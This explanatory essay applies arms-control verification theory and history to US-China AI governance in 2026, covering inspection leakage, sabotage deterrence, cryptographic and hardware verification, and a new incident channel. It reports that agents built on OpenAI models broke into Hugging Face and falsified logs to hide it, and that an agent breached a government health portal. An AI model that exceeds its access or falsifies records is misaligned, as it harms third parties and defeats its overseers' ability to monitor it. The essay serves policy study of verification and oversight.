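In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces. Fearon's reasoning about war implies that rivals could save the money by agreeing in advance on the outcome of an arms race. Their failure to do so is usually explained by each side's fear that the other would cheat. A state can show that it is not cheating by letting its rival inspect, but Coe and Vaynman argue that this creates a transparency-security trade-off, because inspections that prove compliance may also show the rival how weak the state is or how to attack it.

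### Two requirements for a deal

In their model, countries A and B bargain over a set of disputed issues, and A wants to prevent B from building new weapons. In each round, A either offers B a settlement or starts a costly conflict, which could be a war or an arms race. B decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest secretly in weapons. A may detect the investment before it succeeds, and is more likely to do so if B has admitted inspectors.

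A deal has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, detection must be likely enough that B would lose by cheating. Under the security requirement, inspections must not improve A's prospects in a conflict so much that A would rather fight than keep the deal.

Some illustrative numbers, which are not Coe and Vaynman's, show how these requirements can clash:

- The disputed issues are worth 100 in total. Both countries value a payoff in the next round at 99% of the same payoff now.
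- A conflict is worth 55 to A and 30 to B, and destroys the other 15.
- Investing in weapons costs B 1 a round and has a 20% chance of success. Once armed, B could get 70.

Without a deal, B would arm, so A would start a conflict at once. A deal saves the 15 that a conflict would destroy, and A can offer B all 15 as a reward for complying.

If B cheats, it has a 20% chance of getting 70 instead of 30. After discounting and subtracting the cost of 1, the expected gain is 6.9. But B loses the reward of 15 if its investment succeeds or if A detects it. If *τ* is the chance that A detects an unsuccessful investment, the expected loss is 0.99 × (0.2 + 0.8*τ*) × 15. The loss is at least as large as the gain when *τ* is about 33% or more.

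The security requirement depends on what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. B would have a 20% chance of getting 70 and would otherwise face a conflict worth 30 to it, for an expected value of about 37 after subtracting the cost. That leaves 63 for A. If the inspectors' discoveries made a conflict worth more than 63 to A, no division of the 100 would satisfy both.

Suppose A can detect 10% of attempts by spying alone. Inspections can raise that figure, but what they reveal shifts some of the value of a conflict from B to A:

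| Value shifted to A for each extra 10 points of detection | Least detection that deters B | Most detection before A prefers conflict | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | No limit | Yes |
| 1 | 38% | 90% | Yes |
| 2 | 45% | 50% | Barely |
| 3 | 57% | 37% | No |

Further down the table, A has better prospects in a conflict and so gets a larger share of the deal. B then gains less from complying and is more tempted to cheat, so the minimum level of detection needed to deter it is higher.

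Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections gave nothing away, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. If A saw B's cheating immediately, A could respond as it would have without a deal. This may not hold for an AI pause, because a leader that had stopped would need time to restart. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two countries that can both arm and inspect. A trade-off too severe for either country can then prevent a deal.

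### Iraq after the Gulf War

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors tried to ensure that Iraq gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. In 2002 American intelligence agencies still believed the programmes were active, and the United States invaded the following year.

Spying could not have settled the matter. Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. By 2002 American analysts thought Iraq so skilled at concealment that a lack of evidence proved little.

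Thorough inspections, however, would have endangered Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The palaces where he lived were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that handled concealment of the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places like these, and many American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

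Coe and Vaynman reject the more familiar explanation, which Baliga and Sjöström used, that Saddam wanted to keep his enemies unsure about his weapons. They rely on Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence that Iraq used ambiguity to deter Iran. They conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. This conclusion assumes that the United States wanted to remove Saddam mainly because of the weapons.

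### The great powers between the world wars

At Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of it. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns.

The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as the Allies had shown in Germany after the First World War. But Britain did not want anyone to see how short of supplies it was. The Admiralty wrote that some stocks had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only because other countries did not know.

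Britain worried about what inspections would reveal to France as well as to its enemies. It had promised to defend France against a German attack, and feared that France would stop believing the promise if inspectors exposed the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States feared that inspections would tell Japan too much about American defences in the Philippines.

Another possible explanation is that governments were trying to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this in the conference records or in British and American internal discussions. The governments could not agree which weapons were offensive, and each tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

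### The superpowers and the missile factory

In 1951 the CIA advised that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. The two governments faced this problem again in the 1980s, when they negotiated a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. These missiles were on mobile launchers, which could move at night and escape detection by satellites.

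The United States first proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials began to worry about giving Soviet inspectors the same access to factories that worked on radar and stealth technology. They nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see even the plant that made the cereal.

One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers designed a sensor for the factory gate that used a type of X-ray to measure the second stage without opening the missile's canister. Inspectors could recognise a banned missile without learning the technical details of the permitted one.

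Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the risk. In August 1986 the head of the General Staff warned the Politburo that inspectors would see the disorganisation of Soviet divisions in Europe and "all that shame". The politicians concluded that inspections would embarrass the army more than weaken it, and outvoted him. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that a deal becomes possible when governments see the trade-off as mild. But Mikhail Gorbachev's government may also have judged the risks more leniently because it wanted a treaty. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that Soviet secrecy had never been purely military, because earlier leaders had also feared that openness would make their own people doubt the Soviet system.

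### What satellites changed

A satellite can photograph a missile silo without the host's consent. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze the number of missiles and bombers on each side and send inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that the United States could accept such inspections itself. Eight years later the two countries signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers without inspectors.

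Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the treaty. They add that the negotiators limited launchers because the United States could reliably count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the missiles themselves.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the same treaty differently. By 1962 the United States had identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space and missile programmes. By the early 1970s many missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and took off from well-known sites. American analysts could then easily tell the two apart, and Vaynman and Volpe think this had little to do with better satellites.

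Both changes happened in the same years, so SALT I cannot show which mattered more. The answer matters for AI because a government can buy better satellites but cannot easily make a rival's military model look different from a civilian one.

### Other explanations for failed deals

Some critics think arms control fails because the parties want different things. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia want to overturn the international order the United States defends, so they have no interest in stability as Washington defines it. Coe and Vaynman's model already assumes that the two sides want different things. Even bitter rivals could save the cost of arming, and with good enough monitoring neither would have to trust the other. But a state that expects to win an arms race outright may not accept any terms its rival could offer.

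Governments may also sign for several reasons. John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), argues that successful agreements have served the separate aims of disarmament, stability and advantage at once. Coe and Vaynman reply that a government seeking an advantage should still prefer to get it as cheaply as possible.

A third explanation is domestic politics. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Daley cites Nancy Gallagher, a historian of verification, who found that opponents of a test ban treated any remaining way to cheat as proof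 that the ban was unworkable. According to Coe and Vaynman, such disputes arise only because inspections are dangerous. If inspections were harmless, governments could accept as many as the sceptics wanted.

Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. They chose the three settings to see how widely the theory applied, and those settings include many weapons that nobody seriously negotiated about, so the figure does not mean that the trade-off caused 40% of the spending.

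### Telling civilian from military technology

Vaynman and Volpe suggest two reasons why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Inspectors must look more closely when military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones, and they will see more besides what they came to check when the technology is widespread in the armed forces and the economy.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
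|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects for a deal | Warships and aircraft: spying or restricted inspections may be enough |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections are needed but tolerable | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites since 1970: the "dead zone" |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But they learn little there about the host's tanks, aircraft or wider economy. During talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal civilian nuclear technology, but did not mention any wider threat to the country's security.

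Satellites present both problems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting satellites could reveal too much about American forces and industry.

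Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies and put five in the dead zone. The only agreement covering any of those five is the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no standing international verification system.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. A military AI system may look just like a civilian one unless inspectors can examine its inner workings, and both kinds will be widespread. But they tested their theory only on weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, as well as components such as microprocessors. Their forecast for AI, which they describe as an enabling technology, therefore goes beyond their evidence.

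The prospects for a bargain may also depend on which part of AI a treaty covers. Daley places the computing clusters that train frontier models between missiles and biotechnology. They are large, use a lot of power and depend on a few suppliers, which makes them easier to monitor. But one cluster may serve scientists, companies, spies and soldiers. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they make an exception for superintelligence, where they think imperfect verification would be enough.

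### What an inspector of a data centre would learn

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model above a certain amount of computation without declaring it. Checking this would involve several tasks, and each could reveal something else:

| What the inspector checks | What the inspector needs to see | What else the inspector could learn |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips the site has | The machines and records of deliveries | Its security systems, and how much computing power the country could mobilise |
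| Whether a large training run is under way | Power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are | How often the developer runs experiments, and where its bottlenecks are |
| What a particular run is doing | The training code, the data or copies of the model | Training methods and the model's weights |
| Whether anyone has left a run undeclared | Activity across all sites that could host one | Which sites support military or intelligence work |

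Leaking the weights would probably do the most damage, because anyone who copied them would have the model itself. Stolen methods could matter too. If inspections made copying easier, a follower like the one in Gan's example would catch up sooner after breaking a pause.

Less intrusive checks can also reveal secrets. Daley notes that even brief reports of total chip use could reveal a laboratory's schedule if a rival combined them with satellite images, hiring records and publications. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

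This could create a vicious circle. A government that fears such analysis will hand over less data. Its rival will then be less sure that the government is complying, and the rival's politicians will demand more access. Better analytical tools could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even though they make cheating easier to detect.

Joint research on verification carries a similar risk. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that such research could uncover unknown properties of a model and so help a rival improve its own models.

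### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this kind of vulnerability could be useful. If a state saw that a rival was close to dominating the world through AI, it could sabotage the project, for instance by hacking a training run or bombing a data centre. Since every state would expect this, none would try to gain such dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works only if states know where their rivals' most dangerous projects are and roughly how advanced they are.

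In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the same knowledge gives states a reason to keep inspectors out. In 1963 American analysts thought the Soviets objected to inspections mainly because they would reveal targets and help the United States plan a strike on Soviet weapons. Coe and Vaynman think a similar fear explains why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases.

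Which argument applies depends on how much sabotage is worth to the country that carries it out. In the earlier pause example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race 1.0. If sabotage is worth between 1.0 and 2.5, a country would sabotage a rival that broke the pause but not one that kept it. If it is worth more than 2.5, the country would sabotage even a rival that kept the pause. Knowing more about a rival's sites and defences raises the value of sabotage, while the rival's ability to retaliate lowers it.

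Fear of being attacked first can also undermine the pause. Suppose sabotage is worth 2.0 to the attacker, a country that suffers it gets only 0.2, and whoever strikes first prevents the other from striking. A country that trusted its rival would keep the pause. But if it thought there was more than about a 22% chance that its rival would attack, it would do better to attack first. Discovering that the rival had mapped all its data centres might convince it that the risk was that high.

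Inspectors may tell a rival little new about where large data centres are, since satellites can already find them. They could reveal more about how those sites are defended and which sites matter most. A treaty that limited inspectors to counting chips would give a saboteur less help than one that let them study how each site worked.

### Proving compliance while revealing little

The missile sensor of the 1980s showed inspectors one fact and hid others. Researchers want to do something similar for AI with cryptography and specially designed chips.

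A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend thinks they are identical. Your friend hides them, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether they have changed places. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend knows that the balls are different but not which one is red.

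A developer could in principle use such a proof to show that a training run followed the rules without disclosing its data or weights. But *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that these proofs establish only that the developer trained the model honestly from given inputs. They do not show whether it trained another model elsewhere.

They also require too much computation for frontier models, according to work by the researcher Yonadav Shavit that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes. Shavit instead suggests that inspectors compare a developer's record of its training run with logs from a sample of its chips. The two governments would run the checks on a neutral cluster that both trusted, so neither would have to reveal its secrets to the other.

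Chips could also produce signed certificates of their own activity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes certificates of how much computation a chip has done, what kind of work it was, and detailed facts about the model or its data. If certificates accounted for all the time on every declared chip, those chips would have no time left for a secret training run, though one could still take place on undeclared chips.

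Another proposal would attach a secure processor to AI chips to check how developers use them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how such a device could let an outside evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or design. The developer would not see the test questions, so it could not train the model to behave well only on those. The evaluator and the developer would both learn only the result. Researchers have built a prototype of this kind of test with existing secure hardware.

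These methods are not yet ready for a treaty. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concluded that both cryptographic proofs of training and the secure processor still needed research and development. The secure processor would also have to withstand attacks by a determined state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. A country would be unlikely to trust a device its rival had designed in secret, which is one reason to make the design public.

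Yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if inspectors can keep asking questions. If a site is known to have between 1 and 1,000 racks of chips, an inspector who can ask whether it has more than any number they choose can find the exact figure with ten questions. To prevent this, the parties would have to fix the questions in advance as well as hide the underlying data.

Daley wants a government to be able to check what inspectors have collected, kept and passed on. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says the idea that anyone could do this for frontier computing against a hostile state is still conjecture.

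A third party could do the inspecting and report only whether each side was complying. Both governments would have to believe that it was impartial and that the other side had not infiltrated it the way the CIA infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq.

Joint experiments could help the two sides decide which methods to trust. Egel and Vaynman note that American and Soviet scientists who tested instruments together reached new conclusions about how well they could monitor nuclear explosions. An international group of scientists also spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for such a long process. He proposes short rounds of testing, starting before formal negotiations, to find out what each method detects, how quickly it works and what it gives away.

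## What governments can see of each other's AI programmes in late 2026

By early December 2026 no treaty limited frontier AI, and neither the United States nor China had inspectors in the other's data centres. Each had to judge the other's programme from satellite images, the chip trade, published models, espionage, and what officials chose to say in a dialogue that began that year.

### Data centres and chips

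Large buildings are the easiest part of a rival's programme to see. Satellites can find all except the smaller data centres, but working out what a site of known size can do is much harder.

Suppose, using illustrative figures throughout, that American analysts are sure a Chinese site draws 200 megawatts. If each chip and its cooling need 1 to 2 kilowatts, the site holds 100,000 to 200,000 chips. If those chips run at between half and the full speed of an H100, the site is equivalent to 50,000 to 200,000 H100s. If the developer's algorithms could also be up to three times as efficient as the analysts assume, the uncertainty about what the site can train grows from a factor of four to a factor of 12. Better photographs would not narrow this range, because the analysts already know how much power the site uses.

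The United States' own chip exports are a second source of information. It restricts sales of advanced chips to China but has licensed some, such as Nvidia's H200, as VOA notes. A seller knows how many chips it has delivered, though not always where they end up. President Trump said in November that he would keep the restrictions and might sell China only older chips. He also acknowledged that China would develop its own if the United States refused to supply them, according to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). If China does so, export controls may slow it down but also leave Washington with a less accurate count of Chinese chips.

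Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet, so a survey of data centres inside China could miss some of their computing power. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American curbs that affect data centres in third countries. If Chinese developers obey such rules, more of the computing power they use will be inside China, where it is easier to estimate, but any foreign use that evades the rules will be harder to trace.

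### How large is the American lead?

American observers broadly agree that the United States is ahead in AI. Trump says it is first and China second. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported.

Comparisons of published models can mislead, however, because developers may use a model internally for months before they release it. If the seven-month American lead in the earlier examples is the time between the releases of equally good models, the true lead is seven months plus the time the American developers held their model back, minus the time the Chinese developers held back theirs.

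| American models stay internal for | Chinese models stay internal for | Gap between published models | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 7 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 7 months | 12 months |
| 1 month | 5 months | 7 months | 3 months |

Identical benchmark scores are compatible with an American lead of 12 months or of three, and the difference could matter a good deal in a race. Suppose, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that enmity is 0.9 and China could save a year by abandoning safety work. If both countries know that the lead is 12 months, the United States can take full precautions. If they know that it is three months, the American safety level falls to about 0.28, which means a 72% chance of disaster.

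Each government can ask its own developers how long they keep models internal before releasing them, but has to guess the figure for its rival. If American officials know that their developers wait six months, and think that Chinese developers wait between zero and six, they will estimate the true gap at seven to 13 months. If Chinese officials know that their developers wait one month, and think that American developers wait between zero and six, they will estimate it at six to 12 months. The two ranges overlap, but each side would need the other's figure to narrow its own estimate.

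Governments may not know much about their own developers either. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI competition, companies tended to emphasise safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* concludes that states will constantly be catching up with the effects of the previous generation of AI unless they regulate the pace of progress or invest in anticipating it. It adds that anyone relying on public information probably has a limited or flawed picture. A government in that position is closer to Emery-Xu and colleagues' case of unknown information, in which a country does not know its own strength, than to the case of private information that most bargaining models assume.

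### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

In 2026, governments learned something about the danger from accidents that became public. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. According to VOA, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

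Because the reports were public, American and Chinese officials could read the same evidence, and each side could assume that the other had read it too. Abraham and colleagues call for common knowledge of the danger, and this is a step towards it.

But both incidents involved an American company's models. Chinese officials could conclude that advanced agents are dangerous whoever builds them, which would favour mutual restraint. They could also conclude that American developers are careless, which would strengthen the motive Tan calls a saviour premium, the belief that it is safer to develop advanced AI first. American officials learned nothing from the incidents about whether Chinese agents had behaved similarly.

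Both governments began to discuss such failures. Before the two presidents met in Washington in September, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks. He named uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

It is less clear how seriously either leadership takes the danger. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and people had to watch it. The next day he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but repeated his claim that whoever wins AI wins. Chinese officials who took these remarks at face value would conclude that he saw a large prize and a modest risk, and would expect the United States to keep racing. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always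 remain under human control, but a government can say this and still race.

Both governments lack some of the same knowledge about how AI could affect a war, so they can't learn it from each other. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war.

### The dialogue, as each side describes it

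In May, after Trump visited Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the Chinese and US governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 24 September the Chinese commerce ministry said the first dialogue had taken place during the latest round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

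The White House announced its "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" the following day. It said the next exchange of views on risks and benefits would take place by November, and that the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". In November, Global Times still used "artificial intelligence" in its account of what Xi said.

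Bessent gave the fullest American description in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems. In Shenzhen, Xi spoke more generally of communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks.

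Neither man mentioned sharing figures on chips or capabilities. If the exchange goes as Bessent described, each government will learn how the other tests its models, though not necessarily what the tests found. Even a list of tests would be informative, since a government that checks whether its models can escape control presumably thinks they might. Each side could therefore learn more about the other's fears from such talks, but little about its strength.

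McGuire thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. But he thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can accommodate.

### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, and the Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. CNA reported that the White House had not released its own account by the next day.

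It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange that the White House had promised. It was still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and neither government appears to have announced one by early December.

The dates of other working-level meetings that month became public. The new Board of Trade met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and that a military maritime group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The lack of a similar announcement about AI is weak evidence that no separate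 session took place. The first AI dialogue was part of a round of trade talks, and a second could have been too. The presidents may also have regarded their own conversation as the exchange.

Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

### What an alert would reveal

The incident channel could give each government some information about accidents in the other's programme, but its design remained vague. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a report in Greek. EconoTimes reported that by mid-November officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

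Experts who spoke to VOA expected different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

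Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, a lack of alerts through the channel is weak evidence that no incident has happened. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious incident in China in a given year. If Chinese officials hear about half of such incidents and pass on 60% of those, the chance of an alert is 9%. A year without an alert would then lower the American estimate of the chance that an incident had happened from 30% to 23%. If Chinese officials heard about 90% of incidents and passed on 90% of those, a year without an alert would lower it to about 8%.

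An alert could also prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. But a government that had launched an attack might call it an accident, so the victim would have reason to doubt any explanation given afterwards. A warning would be more believable if it arrived before the victim had noticed anything, because an attacker would not want to give one. The government could send it in time only if the developer noticed the problem before the victim did and reported it at once.

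Sisson thinks both leaders should learn quickly of an incident affecting nuclear command systems. In September the US and China also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Korea Times reported that their armed forces were negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but that disagreements within the US administration had slowed the talks.

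The channel would do little to expose cheating on a future pause, since a government that had secretly restarted its programme would be very unlikely to report itself. If an accident happened at a secret site, that government would face a difficult choice, because warning its rival would also reveal the site.

### Promises that outsiders cannot check

With no agreed limit on frontier models, governments have nothing to verify. The closest thing they have to a limit on AI is the unwritten understanding that humans will stay involved in military decisions, and it shows how hard verification could be. An observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer weighed the decision or approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds. Liao warned that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine.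 Each country could then still claim that humans had been involved.

Governments might learn something about each other's AI programmes from the developers. In September 2026 AI companies pledged to let outside evaluators work inside them, much as Fudenberg and Koh suggest in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. These evaluators could learn how far the companies' internal progress is ahead of what they have published.

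That would help a rival government only if it trusted the evaluators and received their findings. An American evaluator who reported to an American company, or to Washington, would not inform Beijing. It might even make knowledge more one-sided, because American officials would learn more about American strength and Chinese officials would not. The companies' pledges are also voluntary, and neither government has turned them into an arrangement the other could rely on.

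If Chinese developers made similar pledges, the two governments could ask their evaluators to answer a few agreed questions, such as whether either side had an undisclosed model above a certain capability. This would shorten the delay before each side learned of the other's progress, though it would be much less than an inspection treaty.

### Stolen knowledge

Governments learn some of what they know about each other's AI programmes by spying, and outsiders can only guess how much. The game Intelligence Rising gives a rough idea of what players do when they are free to spy. Its organisers reviewed 43 sessions played between 2020 and 2024 and found that theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events.

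Teams also often reached transformative AI at about the same time. Theft may be part of the reason, since it helps a follower keep up, although the organisers do not say so. When a race split the players into national blocs, the losing side often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. In these games, knowing that a rival was about to win could lead to an attack instead of a bargain.

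Players sometimes agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, but they struggled to establish trust and often deceived each other. The organisers came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement that guarantees each state's autonomy, whatever its political system. Such a guarantee would give a government less to fear if it discovered that it was behind.

These patterns are what three facilitators recalled in structured interviews with an independent specialist, not counts of how often each thing happened.

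A government may not discover a theft for years. If China had copied an American model, American officials might overestimate their lead, and Chinese officials would have a reason not to correct them. Fear of losing secrets could also limit the new incident channel. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that its survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

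### How complete each kind of knowledge is

Both governments know much more about the physical size of each other's programmes than about anything else.

| What a government wants to know about its rival | How much it knows in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Location and power use of large data centres | Nearly complete |
| Small sites, hidden chips and computing power rented abroad | Mostly absent |
| Capability of published models | Nearly complete, but late by as long as the developer kept the model internal |
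| Capability of internal models | One-sided: each country's developers know their own, and its government may not |
| How dangerous the technology is | Mostly absent on both sides, apart from incidents that become public after the event |
| How dangerous the rival thinks it is | Vague, because leaders' public statements are general and sometimes contradictory |
| Whether the rival is complying with a limit | Absent, because there is no agreed limit on frontier models and no inspection |
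| Technical secrets | One-sided, and the victim of a theft may not know about it |
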